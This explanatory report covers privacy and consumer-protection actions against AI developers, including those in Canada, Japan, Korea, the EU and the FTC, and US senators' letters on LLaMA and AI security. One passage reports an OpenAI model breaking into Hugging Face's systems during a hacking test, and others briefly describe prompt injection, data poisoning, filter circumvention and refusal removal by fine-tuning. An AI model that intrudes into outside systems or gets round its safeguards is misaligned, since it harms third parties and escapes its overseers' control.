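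The regulators accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose and that OpenAI's use of people's conversations with ChatGPT was proportionate. They objected to OpenAI's collection of text from websites and outside suppliers, which they called "overbroad" because of its scale and because it included medical information, opinions on sensitive topics and information about children. OpenAI had described the personal information in its training text as incidental. The regulators agreed that the company had not set out to gather it, but found the amounts too large to be incidental.

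The four Canadian privacy offices also found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent, had not warned users enough about false answers and had given people no effective way to see, correct or delete their data. But they closed the case differently, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. The federal commissioner declared the complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI's new measures would greatly reduce the remaining risk. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because models trained on scraped data violate their consent rules, and Quebec left the consent issue unresolved too. OpenAI cannot easily fix this, because it has no practical way to ask permission from everyone mentioned on a web page.

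By then OpenAI had retired the models in question. For newer ones it had built a filter that detects and masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training text. It promised further steps within three to six months, including a warning to people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats. It also promised quarterly reports until it had finished. Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can recommend changes but cannot order them or impose fines. In his office's news release on the findings, he said that current privacy laws apply to AI but need modernising.

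### Guidance in Japan, a small fine in South Korea

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission moved much faster and asked for less. On 1 June 2023 it warned OpenAI under Article 147 of the privacy act not to acquire sensitive personal information, such as medical histories, without consent. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023) lists four steps for training data:

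1. Try to keep sensitive information out of the text it collects.
2. Reduce whatever sensitive information has got in, as soon as possible after collection.
3. Delete or anonymise any that it still finds, before turning the text into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting such information from a particular site or supplier if the person concerned or the commission asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

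The commission also told OpenAI to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it does with their information. It named no penalty or deadline but kept the option of further action. It said it was weighing people's rights against public benefits such as innovation and productivity. In a separate notice, it warned businesses that they might break the law by typing customers' data into a chatbot whose provider uses prompts for training.

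Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), a newsletter from a Tokyo law firm, treats the warning as the first of its kind. According to MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, privacy experts disagreed about the warning's merits but agreed that the commission probably wanted to show it was paying attention before G7 privacy regulators met that month.

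South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began with OpenAI's March 2023 leak, which exposed the details of 687 Korean subscribers. Korean law required OpenAI to report the leak within 24 hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The company missed the deadline, and on 26 July the commission fined it 3.6 million won. The commission imposed no penalty for poor security, because its technical experts concluded that OpenAI had not neglected normally expected safeguards. Italy's Garante later imposed a penalty over a hundred times larger for the same reporting failure, although the leak affected fewer people in Italy.

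The Korean commission also reviewed ChatGPT's sign-up process and privacy policy. It found that the policy was available only in English, that OpenAI did not obtain consent properly, and that the company accepted users from the age of 13, although Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. OpenAI promised to comply by 15 September, when an amended privacy act took effect, and the commission issued only recommendations on these points. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports that the commission asked where OpenAI had found its Korean training text and how it handled personal data, but the answers were too general for a thorough assessment.

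The commission then began inspecting AI services across the industry in November 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*. The following March it recommended that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn improve their privacy measures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024). Two years later it was still finding basic faults, such as apps that made people log in before they could read the privacy policy, as Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* reported.

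### Ireland and the delay of Bard

In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority under the GDPR, that it would launch Bard in the EU within the week. According to Silicon Republic, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the commission had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires organisations to complete this assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk, working out how their use of personal data could harm people and how they will reduce the risk.

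Google delayed the launch and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July. A commission spokesperson said the company had first increased transparency and changed the controls for users, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Users could now see how Google used their data and opt out of some of those uses.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) made a similar request in a letter of 15 June, asking Google for any impact assessments it had produced for Bard or PaLM 2, the model behind it. Bard had already been open to British users since March. The Irish commission, by contrast, asked its questions while Google was still waiting to enter a large market, so the company had a strong reason to answer quickly.

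### The European task force

Several other European authorities looked into ChatGPT before OpenAI had a lead regulator in the EU. Spain's authority announced an investigation on 13 April, according to a Japanese government overview of foreign responses. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that France received at least five complaints and that several German states opened inquiries. Under the GDPR, the authorities could demand information from OpenAI and audit its use of data.

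The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) created a task force on 13 April 2023 because separate investigations of ChatGPT could have led to contradictory results. Its purpose was to exchange information and foster cooperation on possible enforcement, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). The task force could not fine OpenAI or give it orders. Several authorities sent the company a joint list of questions drawn up by the task force, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. In June, Bertuzzi wrote in *The latest dimension of the global race for an AI governance framework* that the collaboration was slow and that the authorities were waiting for OpenAI to clarify how its system worked.

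In January 2024 the Board asked the task force to publish its interim results, which appeared in May as the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, summarizes the main points.

The task force examined OpenAI's claim that it had a legitimate interest in training on web text, which would give it a legal basis for doing so. OpenAI would have to identify the interest, show that it needed the data to pursue it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards could help its case, such as leaving out public social media profiles, or deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The task force accepted that nobody could examine so much text item by item, but held that OpenAI must prove its safeguards work. The GDPR relaxes its ban on using health data and other sensitive categories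 where people have "manifestly" made them public. The task force held that information does not meet this test just because it is on an open web page, as 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) explains.

On accuracy, the task force distinguished ChatGPT's training text from its answers. OpenAI collects the text to train a model, not to inform anyone about a particular person, but users may well take the answers as fact. The task force wanted OpenAI to explain that ChatGPT generates its answers from probabilities and may make things up. Such warnings help users but are not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

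The transparency rules depend on where the data come from. OpenAI may not have to notify each person mentioned in scraped text if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It must tell users if it will train on what they type, and it cannot use its terms of service to make them responsible for GDPR compliance.

The task force did not decide whether OpenAI had met any of these standards. It called its views preliminary and described them as a "common denominator" among authorities whose investigations were still open, according to The Star's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). Ireland's regulator had by then become OpenAI's lead authority, so the task force said in a footnote that other authorities should transfer their cases on continuing breaches to it.

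In October 2023, for example, a person complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI, and the authority transferred the complaint to Dublin in April 2024. The Data Protection Commission (2025) issued its decision on 9 May 2025, citing the Board's guidelines on amicable settlements, in which a company and a complainant resolve the matter between them. Such a settlement resolves one person's complaint and sets no rule for how companies may train their models.

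### The Board's opinion and Ireland's later work

In June 2024, after pressure from the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion that would apply across Europe. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) lists the three questions it addressed.

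One question was whether a trained model counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to the model itself. The Board told regulators to judge this case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to use it to identify anyone in the training data, or to extract personal data by asking it questions. Another question was whether legitimate interest can justify building and using a model. The Board said it can, if the company passes the three-part test the task force had described.

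The EDPB opinion also covers models that developers trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and the same company keeps using it, regulators must assess the consequences case by case. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether its later use is lawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* adds that regulators may still impose fines, temporarily limit processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The opinion therefore gives developers a reason to remove personal data even after training, although it does not settle whether any particular model is lawful.

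Meta resumed its plans in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to strip identifying details from the data and filter the model's answers. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked the High Court to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. In 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European data for AI training, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In February 2026 it opened another, into reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

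The Irish Data Protection Commission does most of its AI work outside formal inquiries. It questions companies about their products and recommends changes, as it describes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). On 4 December 2026 it announced another result of this work in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). Several technology companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach, and they have now promised not to.

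### Few decisions, many changes

The Cross-Border Data Forum's article argues that this activity produced little law. By March 2026, European authorities had issued only one final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period, the Italian fine, and the Court of Rome had just annulled it. A formal decision clarifies the law for every developer, whereas a negotiated change binds only the company that agreed to it. Canada's regulators ruled on the substance, but they did so three years after the complaint, and their ruling covered models that OpenAI no longer offered.

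The same article also presents the opposing case, that regulators got companies to change products without fining them. The evidence is strongest where a company was waiting to go ahead and changed its plans first, as Google did with Bard and Meta did with its training on public posts. X gave up its use of public posts while facing a court application.

Other changes are harder to credit to regulators. The article lists OpenAI's European presence as a result of their pressure, but OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary before Italy's order. The Canadian regulators counted ChatGPT's web search as an improvement in accuracy because users can check the sources it cites, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to add it.

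Regulators were most effective at changing things that didn't require a company to rebuild its model, such as notices, opt-outs and launch dates. They had much less effect on the use of data that models had already been trained on. The Garante referred the question of whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data from the web to the Irish commission, which had published no enforcement decision on it by March 2026. Regulators in British Columbia and Alberta have concluded that OpenAI could not do so under their provinces' consent rules, but it still offers ChatGPT in both provinces.

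## The US Federal Trade Commission's demand to OpenAI

While privacy regulators elsewhere examined ChatGPT, the US Federal Trade Commission questioned OpenAI under consumer law. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published the FTC's 20-page demand for answers and documents from the company. The FTC appears never to have announced how that inquiry ended. It has since opened other inquiries, and state attorneys general have begun to use similar powers.

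### Section 5 and the joint statement

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids businesses to use "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", according to *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important, either by making a false claim or by leaving out a fact they need. It is unfair if it causes harm that consumers cannot avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh, according to *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a commentary from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Neither definition is limited to particular technologies, so the FTC can apply both to products that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

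In April 2023 officials from the FTC, the Department of Justice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission declared in a joint statement that their agencies' existing powers "apply to the use of automated systems". The statement dealt with discrimination and bias and created no new duties, but it showed companies that the agencies would not wait for Congress to write an AI law.

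The Center for AI and Digital Policy, the advocacy group that wanted the FTC to stop new GPT releases, had already filed a complaint about GPT-4 with the agency on 30 March, the same day as Italy's emergency order. The group added a supplement on 10 July, three days before the demand became public, as LexBlog noted. This timing does not prove that the complaint caused the inquiry. Several class actions over privacy and intellectual property had also reached the courts in the previous month.

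### What the FTC asked

The FTC sent OpenAI 49 questions and asked for 17 classes of documents. It was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that involved privacy or data security, or that risked harm to consumers, "including reputational harm". The FTC also meant to decide whether seeking money from the company would serve the public interest, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

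Many of the questions concerned training data. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had scraped its text from websites or bought it from others, what kinds of content it contained, how the company had vetted it, and what it had done to remove personal information. ArentFox Schiff suggested that the FTC might treat training a model on social network posts as a breach of Section 5, because people disclose information in those posts for one purpose and the company uses it for another. The FTC would have had to show deception or unfair harm under Section 5, whereas the GDPR required OpenAI itself to show a legal basis for using such text.

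SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the FTC asked how OpenAI evaluated a new model's safety before releasing it. The FTC also asked for complaints about the "safety challenges" that OpenAI had listed in the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks. These challenges included invented facts, disinformation, and help with weapons and cyberattacks. The FTC could compare OpenAI's private findings on these dangers with its public statements.

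The FTC's questions about false statements were unusually specific. It asked for complaints that the models had made "false, misleading, disparaging, or harmful" statements about individuals, and for OpenAI's procedures for handling them. It also asked how the company tested whether a product could produce such statements about real people, how it decided who counted as a public figure, and whether the models treated public figures differently.

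The FTC requested every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities or accuracy of OpenAI's products, along with every disclosure of their limitations. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, the agency also requested any research into what consumers understood about the products, and a description of how OpenAI sold them to businesses. The security questions covered the March data leak, OpenAI's supervision of outside firms that connected their software to its models, and "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions.

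### What a recipient must do and what may follow

The FTC gave OpenAI 14 days to arrange a telephone meeting with the agency's lawyers and required it to stop any routine destruction of relevant documents, according to The National's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe* (2023). A company can negotiate the scope of such a demand, and a court can enforce it.

Many investigations end once the company's answers satisfy the FTC. Otherwise the FTC may sue or negotiate a consent decree, a settlement that binds the company to new practices. The Regulatory Review gives two examples. Flo Health, whose app tracks periods and fertility, reportedly sold health data to other companies. It had to notify its users and tell the buyers to destroy the data. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 and accepted new privacy requirements.

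The Facebook penalty is a poor guide to what OpenAI risked. Facebook paid the $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an order from its 2011 privacy settlement with the FTC, whereas Section 5 generally carries no fine for a first violation. The more serious threat to an AI developer was algorithmic disgorgement, a remedy mentioned by Mintz in which the FTC makes a company delete models it built with improperly obtained data.

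### Whether a chatbot's false statement can break the law

In June 2023 a radio host in Georgia sued OpenAI for defamation, alleging that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzling money. The case shows that such an error does not fit easily under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

To call it deception, the FTC would have to identify something misleading that OpenAI had told consumers. If the company had advertised ChatGPT as a reliable source of facts, the invented crime would be evidence that the advertisement was false. But OpenAI had warned since launch that ChatGPT produced plausible but incorrect answers, so the FTC would need to argue that ordinary users did not notice or believe the warning. That may be why it asked for research on what consumers understood.

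Unfairness fits better in one respect, because the person described in an answer may never learn that it exists and so cannot avoid the harm, while a user can check the answer before relying on it. The other parts of the test are harder to meet. The FTC would have to show real damage, which is difficult if the only reader disbelieved the statement, and weigh that damage against ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people.

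The FTC could improve its chances by accusing OpenAI of a narrower practice, such as ignoring complaints or releasing a model without testing for false claims about people. OpenAI could fix those failings at little cost compared with withdrawing ChatGPT, so the product's benefits would not justify them. The FTC's questions about complaints and testing suit such a case.

Precedent is of limited help because FTC cases on reputational harm are rare, according to The Regulatory Review. Mintz cites one from 2002, in which the drug company Eli Lilly allegedly disclosed an email list of more than 600 people who used the antidepressant Prozac. That case involved true information that the company held, whereas a chatbot that makes up a crime discloses nothing, and OpenAI does not choose its words. The radio host lost his own defamation case in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly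 because of its warnings about errors. Defamation has different tests from Section 5, but the ruling suggests that judges take such warnings into account.

The FTC's legal position was stronger on data security and broken privacy promises, over which it had brought many cases against other companies. It would still have needed evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and South Korea's regulator found no such evidence when it examined the March leak.

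### Senator Cruz's objections

The inquiry became public at a bad moment for the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. Bartz and Dey noted in *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* that a court had just ruled against her attempt to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. Hours before the news broke, Republicans at a House hearing had accused her of pursuing technology companies too aggressively, according to Hamilton (2023).

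Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, set out the legal case against the inquiry in a letter to Khan dated 11 September, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). Cruz accepted that the FTC could act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that Congress had never authorised it to regulate AI. In an article that May, Khan had proposed to pursue both scammers and the "upstream firms" whose tools enabled them. Cruz replied that the FTC had traditionally dealt with the harm caused by a product's use, not with its design. He compared Khan's approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the Do Not Call Registry.

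Cruz also objected on free speech grounds. He argued that training data contain vast amounts of lawful expression, and that the FTC was asking OpenAI about "disinformation" and "harms of representation", neither of which Congress had outlawed. He also objected to the FTC's questions about users who had written prompts to get round ChatGPT's filters, because he considered such questions a form of surveillance.

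The speech objection is the strongest of these. False advertising has little constitutional protection, but an agency that penalised a company because its model produced misleading statements about politics would face a serious challenge. The FTC could largely avoid that problem by limiting itself to what OpenAI claimed about its products, how it handled personal data and how it responded to complaints.

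The point about design is weaker. The FTC's data-security cases already examine how companies build and protect their systems, because a badly built system can harm customers however carefully they use it. As for authority, Congress wrote Section 5 broadly and did not list the products it covers. The Regulatory Review supported the inquiry on practical grounds, contrasting the FTC's action with lawmakers' slower response and calling the investigation the best available opportunity to set limits for AI products.

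Cruz also questioned the basis for the demand. He said the law requires the FTC to have a "reason to believe" that the recipient possesses evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice. Yet he asked Khan to document her reason to believe that OpenAI had violated Section 5. That is a higher standard, and an agency that already met it would have little need to investigate. Cruz wanted answers by 25 September, including whether the commissioners had voted on the demand. That November, the FTC approved a measure that made it easier to issue such demands in AI investigations, according to Compliance Week.

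### An inquiry with no public ending

No lawsuit, settlement or closing letter from the 2023 inquiry appears to have become public by December 2026. This is not unusual, because the FTC normally keeps its consumer investigations secret and, according to ArentFox Schiff, publishes closing letters only sometimes. The FTC Act lets the agency release some of what it learns when this would serve the public interest.

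People have filed freedom-of-information requests to learn more. Heeter (2023), in *OpenAI Security Practices*, asked for that year's complaints and investigation reports about the company. Wayne (2025), in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, requested the investigative file but treated the inquiry as an antitrust matter. The published correspondence on the two requests gives no outcome for the inquiry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another advocacy group, filed a new complaint with the FTC in October 2024, EPIC's *In re OpenAI* (2024).

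Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI satisfied the FTC, or whether the FTC dropped the matter or kept it open, so they cannot judge whether the demand changed ChatGPT or had any other effect. Keeping an investigation secret protects a company from suspicion before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and it makes firms more willing to hand over sensitive documents. Cruz and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both complained about the leak for similar reasons, and Altman said it did not help build trust.

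Other developers can read the Italian and Canadian decisions to learn what the regulators objected to, but from the FTC they have only a list of questions, and they have that only because somebody leaked the document. The Regulatory Review called the list a high-level checklist of practices likely to meet the FTC's expectations. The checklist is rough, because a company cannot know which answers would have been good enough.

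### Later uses of the same power

| Date | Authority | Recipient | Instrument | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FTC | Seven companies, including OpenAI | Orders to file a special report | Chatbots that act as companions |
| 12 June 2026 | Group of state attorneys general | OpenAI | Subpoena | Effects on users, including minors |
| August 2026 | Alabama's attorney general | OpenAI | Subpoena | A model's intrusion into outside systems |
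| 14 October 2026 | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Civil investigative demands | Safety incidents and safeguards |

The 2025 inquiry used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC require reports from companies to study an industry, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of an offence. It focused on the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies monitored harm before and after release, approved their chatbots' characters, informed users of possible negative effects and shared users' data. Companies that had already provided the same information in response to an earlier order or civil investigative demand could notify the FTC's staff.

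State attorneys general can investigate under their own states' consumer laws without the FTC's permission. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. It covered advertising, OpenAI's methods of keeping people engaged, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general, while Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) mentions only "several states". OpenAI promised to respond constructively. Florida had become the first state to sue the company earlier that month, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI,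 company says*.

Alabama examined the technology more closely. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, an OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) uses the state's deceptive trade practices law to demand all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it. It also orders OpenAI to name every employee who has raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and to provide records of any other unauthorised access by its models.

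The FTC opened its own investigation that summer, and this time confirmed it publicly. The inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

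These investigations extend consumer law beyond the questions raised in 2023, because some of the incidents involved models that the companies had not yet released to any customer. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the model that broke into its systems. The FTC has also asked for the companies' marketing materials, which would let it compare their safety claims to customers with what happened in their tests. A case based on that comparison would depend on what the companies had promised, so it would be harder to bring against a developer that had promised less.

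## US senators' letters to AI companies

In 2023 several US senators sent AI companies long lists of questions about how they tested, secured and released their models. The companies had no legal duty to answer. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June about the leak of LLaMA, and six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights. Mark Warner wrote to ten companies in April and to thirteen in August. No reply to any of these letters appears to have become public. The Senate discussed a licensing law for AI developers but did not pass one.

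### What a senator can demand

Any member of Congress may write to a company, but only a committee can compel it to answer. According to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, individual members may ask private companies to cooperate voluntarily but cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents. Both chambers give their standing committees subpoena power. On most Senate committees, the chair needs the consent of the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority party members, to issue a subpoena.

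If someone defies a subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the person must comply. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. Even a valid subpoena yields only testimony and documents, so a committee cannot use one to make a company withdraw a model, the way Italy's Garante in effect did with ChatGPT.

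Stiff (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Sean M. Stiff* that a letter from a committee can lead to subpoenas and contempt votes. In November 2023, after weeks of refusals, the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of the social media companies Discord, Snap and X to testify about the sexual exploitation of children online, according to *Durbin, Graham Announce Subpoenas to Big Tech CEOs to Testify* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2023). Discord and X would not accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee enlisted the US Marshals Service to deliver them in person. All three executives testified in January 2024.

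Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They wrote to Meta in those roles, and their bipartisan letter made a subpoena more plausible than if either had written alone, though none appears to have followed.

### How LLaMA leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. It let approved applicants download the weights, although it could have given them access through an API instead.

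A week later, a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could get shut down. People also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, but these could not remove copies already on private computers.

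The LLaMA package contained four models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA had beaten GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

### The letter to Mark Zuckerberg

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive on 6 June, three months after the leak (full text in Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023). The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws and can stop a few large firms from dominating the field. But they argued that developers of closed models could respond to abuse more effectively, "at least at this stage" of the technology.

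The senators argued that Meta's protections were so slight that it should have known LLaMA would spread, yet the company appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They also complained that Meta had published little about its safety testing beyond measurements of bias, whereas OpenAI had documented the risks of GPT-4 at length.

The senators also wrote that LLaMA would compose a note from someone posing as a person's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT would refuse to do. They added that LLaMA would give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. People had already used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

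The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was uneven, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, while Meta had released LLaMA as a raw research model. Training LLaMA to refuse such requests would also have given limited protection after the leak, because people with the weights can weaken refusals through further training. The senators' complaint about how Meta distributed the weights was stronger, since Meta could have prevented the leak by not sharing them.

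In their letter, the senators asked Meta nine questions, several with sub-questions, and gave it until 15 June to answer. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whom it had consulted about the risk of a leak, and what it had done since to track copies and misuse. They asked whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model was too capable to publish, and whether it had trained LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users.

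Meta appears never to have published a reply. The technology site VentureBeat reported in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" at a staff meeting that week.

### Intimidation and the release of Llama 2

Critics of the letter feared it would frighten open-source developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on companies that host open models or do business with their developers. He argued that such pressure was a way of "regulating open source without formally regulating open source".

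Others told VentureBeat that the senators had exaggerated the danger. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, said spammers would not use language models because they had much cheaper methods. The senators were also worried about fraud that depends on a convincing personal conversation, and his point does not apply to that.

Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He preferred to regulate how people use a model rather than whether they can obtain it. He said a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had released a better model with 40 billion parameters, and argued that open models would have spread at much the same pace if Meta had kept LLaMA private.

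The letter did not deter Meta. A week after the senators wrote, the company was reportedly working to make the next version of LLaMA available for commercial use (VentureBeat, *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*). On 18 July it released Llama 2 to researchers and businesses. The senators' questions about vetting and leaks were largely irrelevant to the new model, because Meta no longer tried to limit the weights to approved researchers.

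Thierer's fear is hard to test, because a developer that quietly decides against a release leaves no public evidence. Mistral AI was another counterexample, since it published Mistral 7B without restrictions six weeks after receiving a letter from Warner in August. But Meta can afford a large legal department and Mistral AI is French, so a small American developer might have been more cautious than either.

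At a hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal said that Llama 2 had more documentation of its safety work than the first version, but that Meta's business decisions might be "driving its agenda" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). The senators had asked for such documentation, so their letter may have had some influence. Meta also had other reasons to provide it, since the company was launching a commercial product and was about to sign the White House's voluntary commitments.

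The witnesses that day distinguished between current and future open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the risks of models already released were "relatively limited", but he was very concerned about more capable ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest because it sold access to a closed model. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said publishing a dangerous model would open the door to "all the bad actors". He wanted the government to define what counts as dangerous and to make sure developers evaluate models carefully before release.

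Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended openness before Warner's intelligence committee on 19 September. He argued that shared models let more people find weaknesses and help democracies stay ahead of their adversaries, but conceded that not "every model can or should be open" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His opening statement gave no test for deciding when a model is too capable to publish, which was the senators' question.

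### Warner's letters of April and August

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and treated AI mainly as a security problem. On 26 April he wrote to Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, OpenAI, Percipient.ai, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) contains his 16 questions, which he wanted answered by 26 May.

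Warner singled out three weaknesses that differ from ordinary software flaws. A developer may not know where its training data came from or whether the data are accurate. An attacker may tamper with the data to teach the model something false or harmful (data poisoning), or craft an input that makes a trained model malfunction. Warner asked how the companies dealt with such attacks, how they limited outsiders' access to their models, and how they had handled past security incidents. He also asked whether they followed NIST's voluntary risk framework and which security problems policymakers should address.

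Senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies again on 16 August, after seven of them had made voluntary commitments at the White House. He wrote to those seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and to six others (Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI). He asked the six others what they planned to do to make their products more secure and transparent (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures*, 2023).

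Some of the July commitments applied only to a company's largest models. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories asking them to extend all the commitments to less capable models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023). He reasoned that these models could be misused most often because more people use them. Developers had also published the weights of a growing number of capable models, and Warner thought such models would benefit from similar checks before release.

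He then asked for new promises to protect the public. Companies were to use their development practices, licence terms and monitoring to prevent five kinds of misuse:

- making intimate images of people without their consent, including images of child sexual abuse
- social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour
- real-time facial recognition without legal safeguards
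- malicious hacking
- the production of biological or chemical agents

The developer of an open-weight model can forbid these uses in its licence, but it cannot see what people do with their copies.

Warner wrote that the July commitments resembled many of the requests in his April letters. The White House had negotiated with the companies directly, so the resemblance does not prove that his letters led to the commitments. He acknowledged that Congress was responsible for binding rules and described the commitments as useful in the meantime.

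### Which answers became public

| Date | Sender | Recipients | Subject | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2023 | Warner | Ten AI companies | Security of AI systems | No published replies found |
| 6 June 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Meta | The LLaMA leak | No published reply found |
| 16 August 2023 | Warner | Thirteen AI companies | Wider voluntary commitments | No published replies found |
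| September 2023 | Markey | Meta | Chatbots and young people | Markey later wrote that Meta ignored a question |
| May 2024 | Warner | 24 technology companies | Misuse of AI, especially in elections | Warner published 20 replies |

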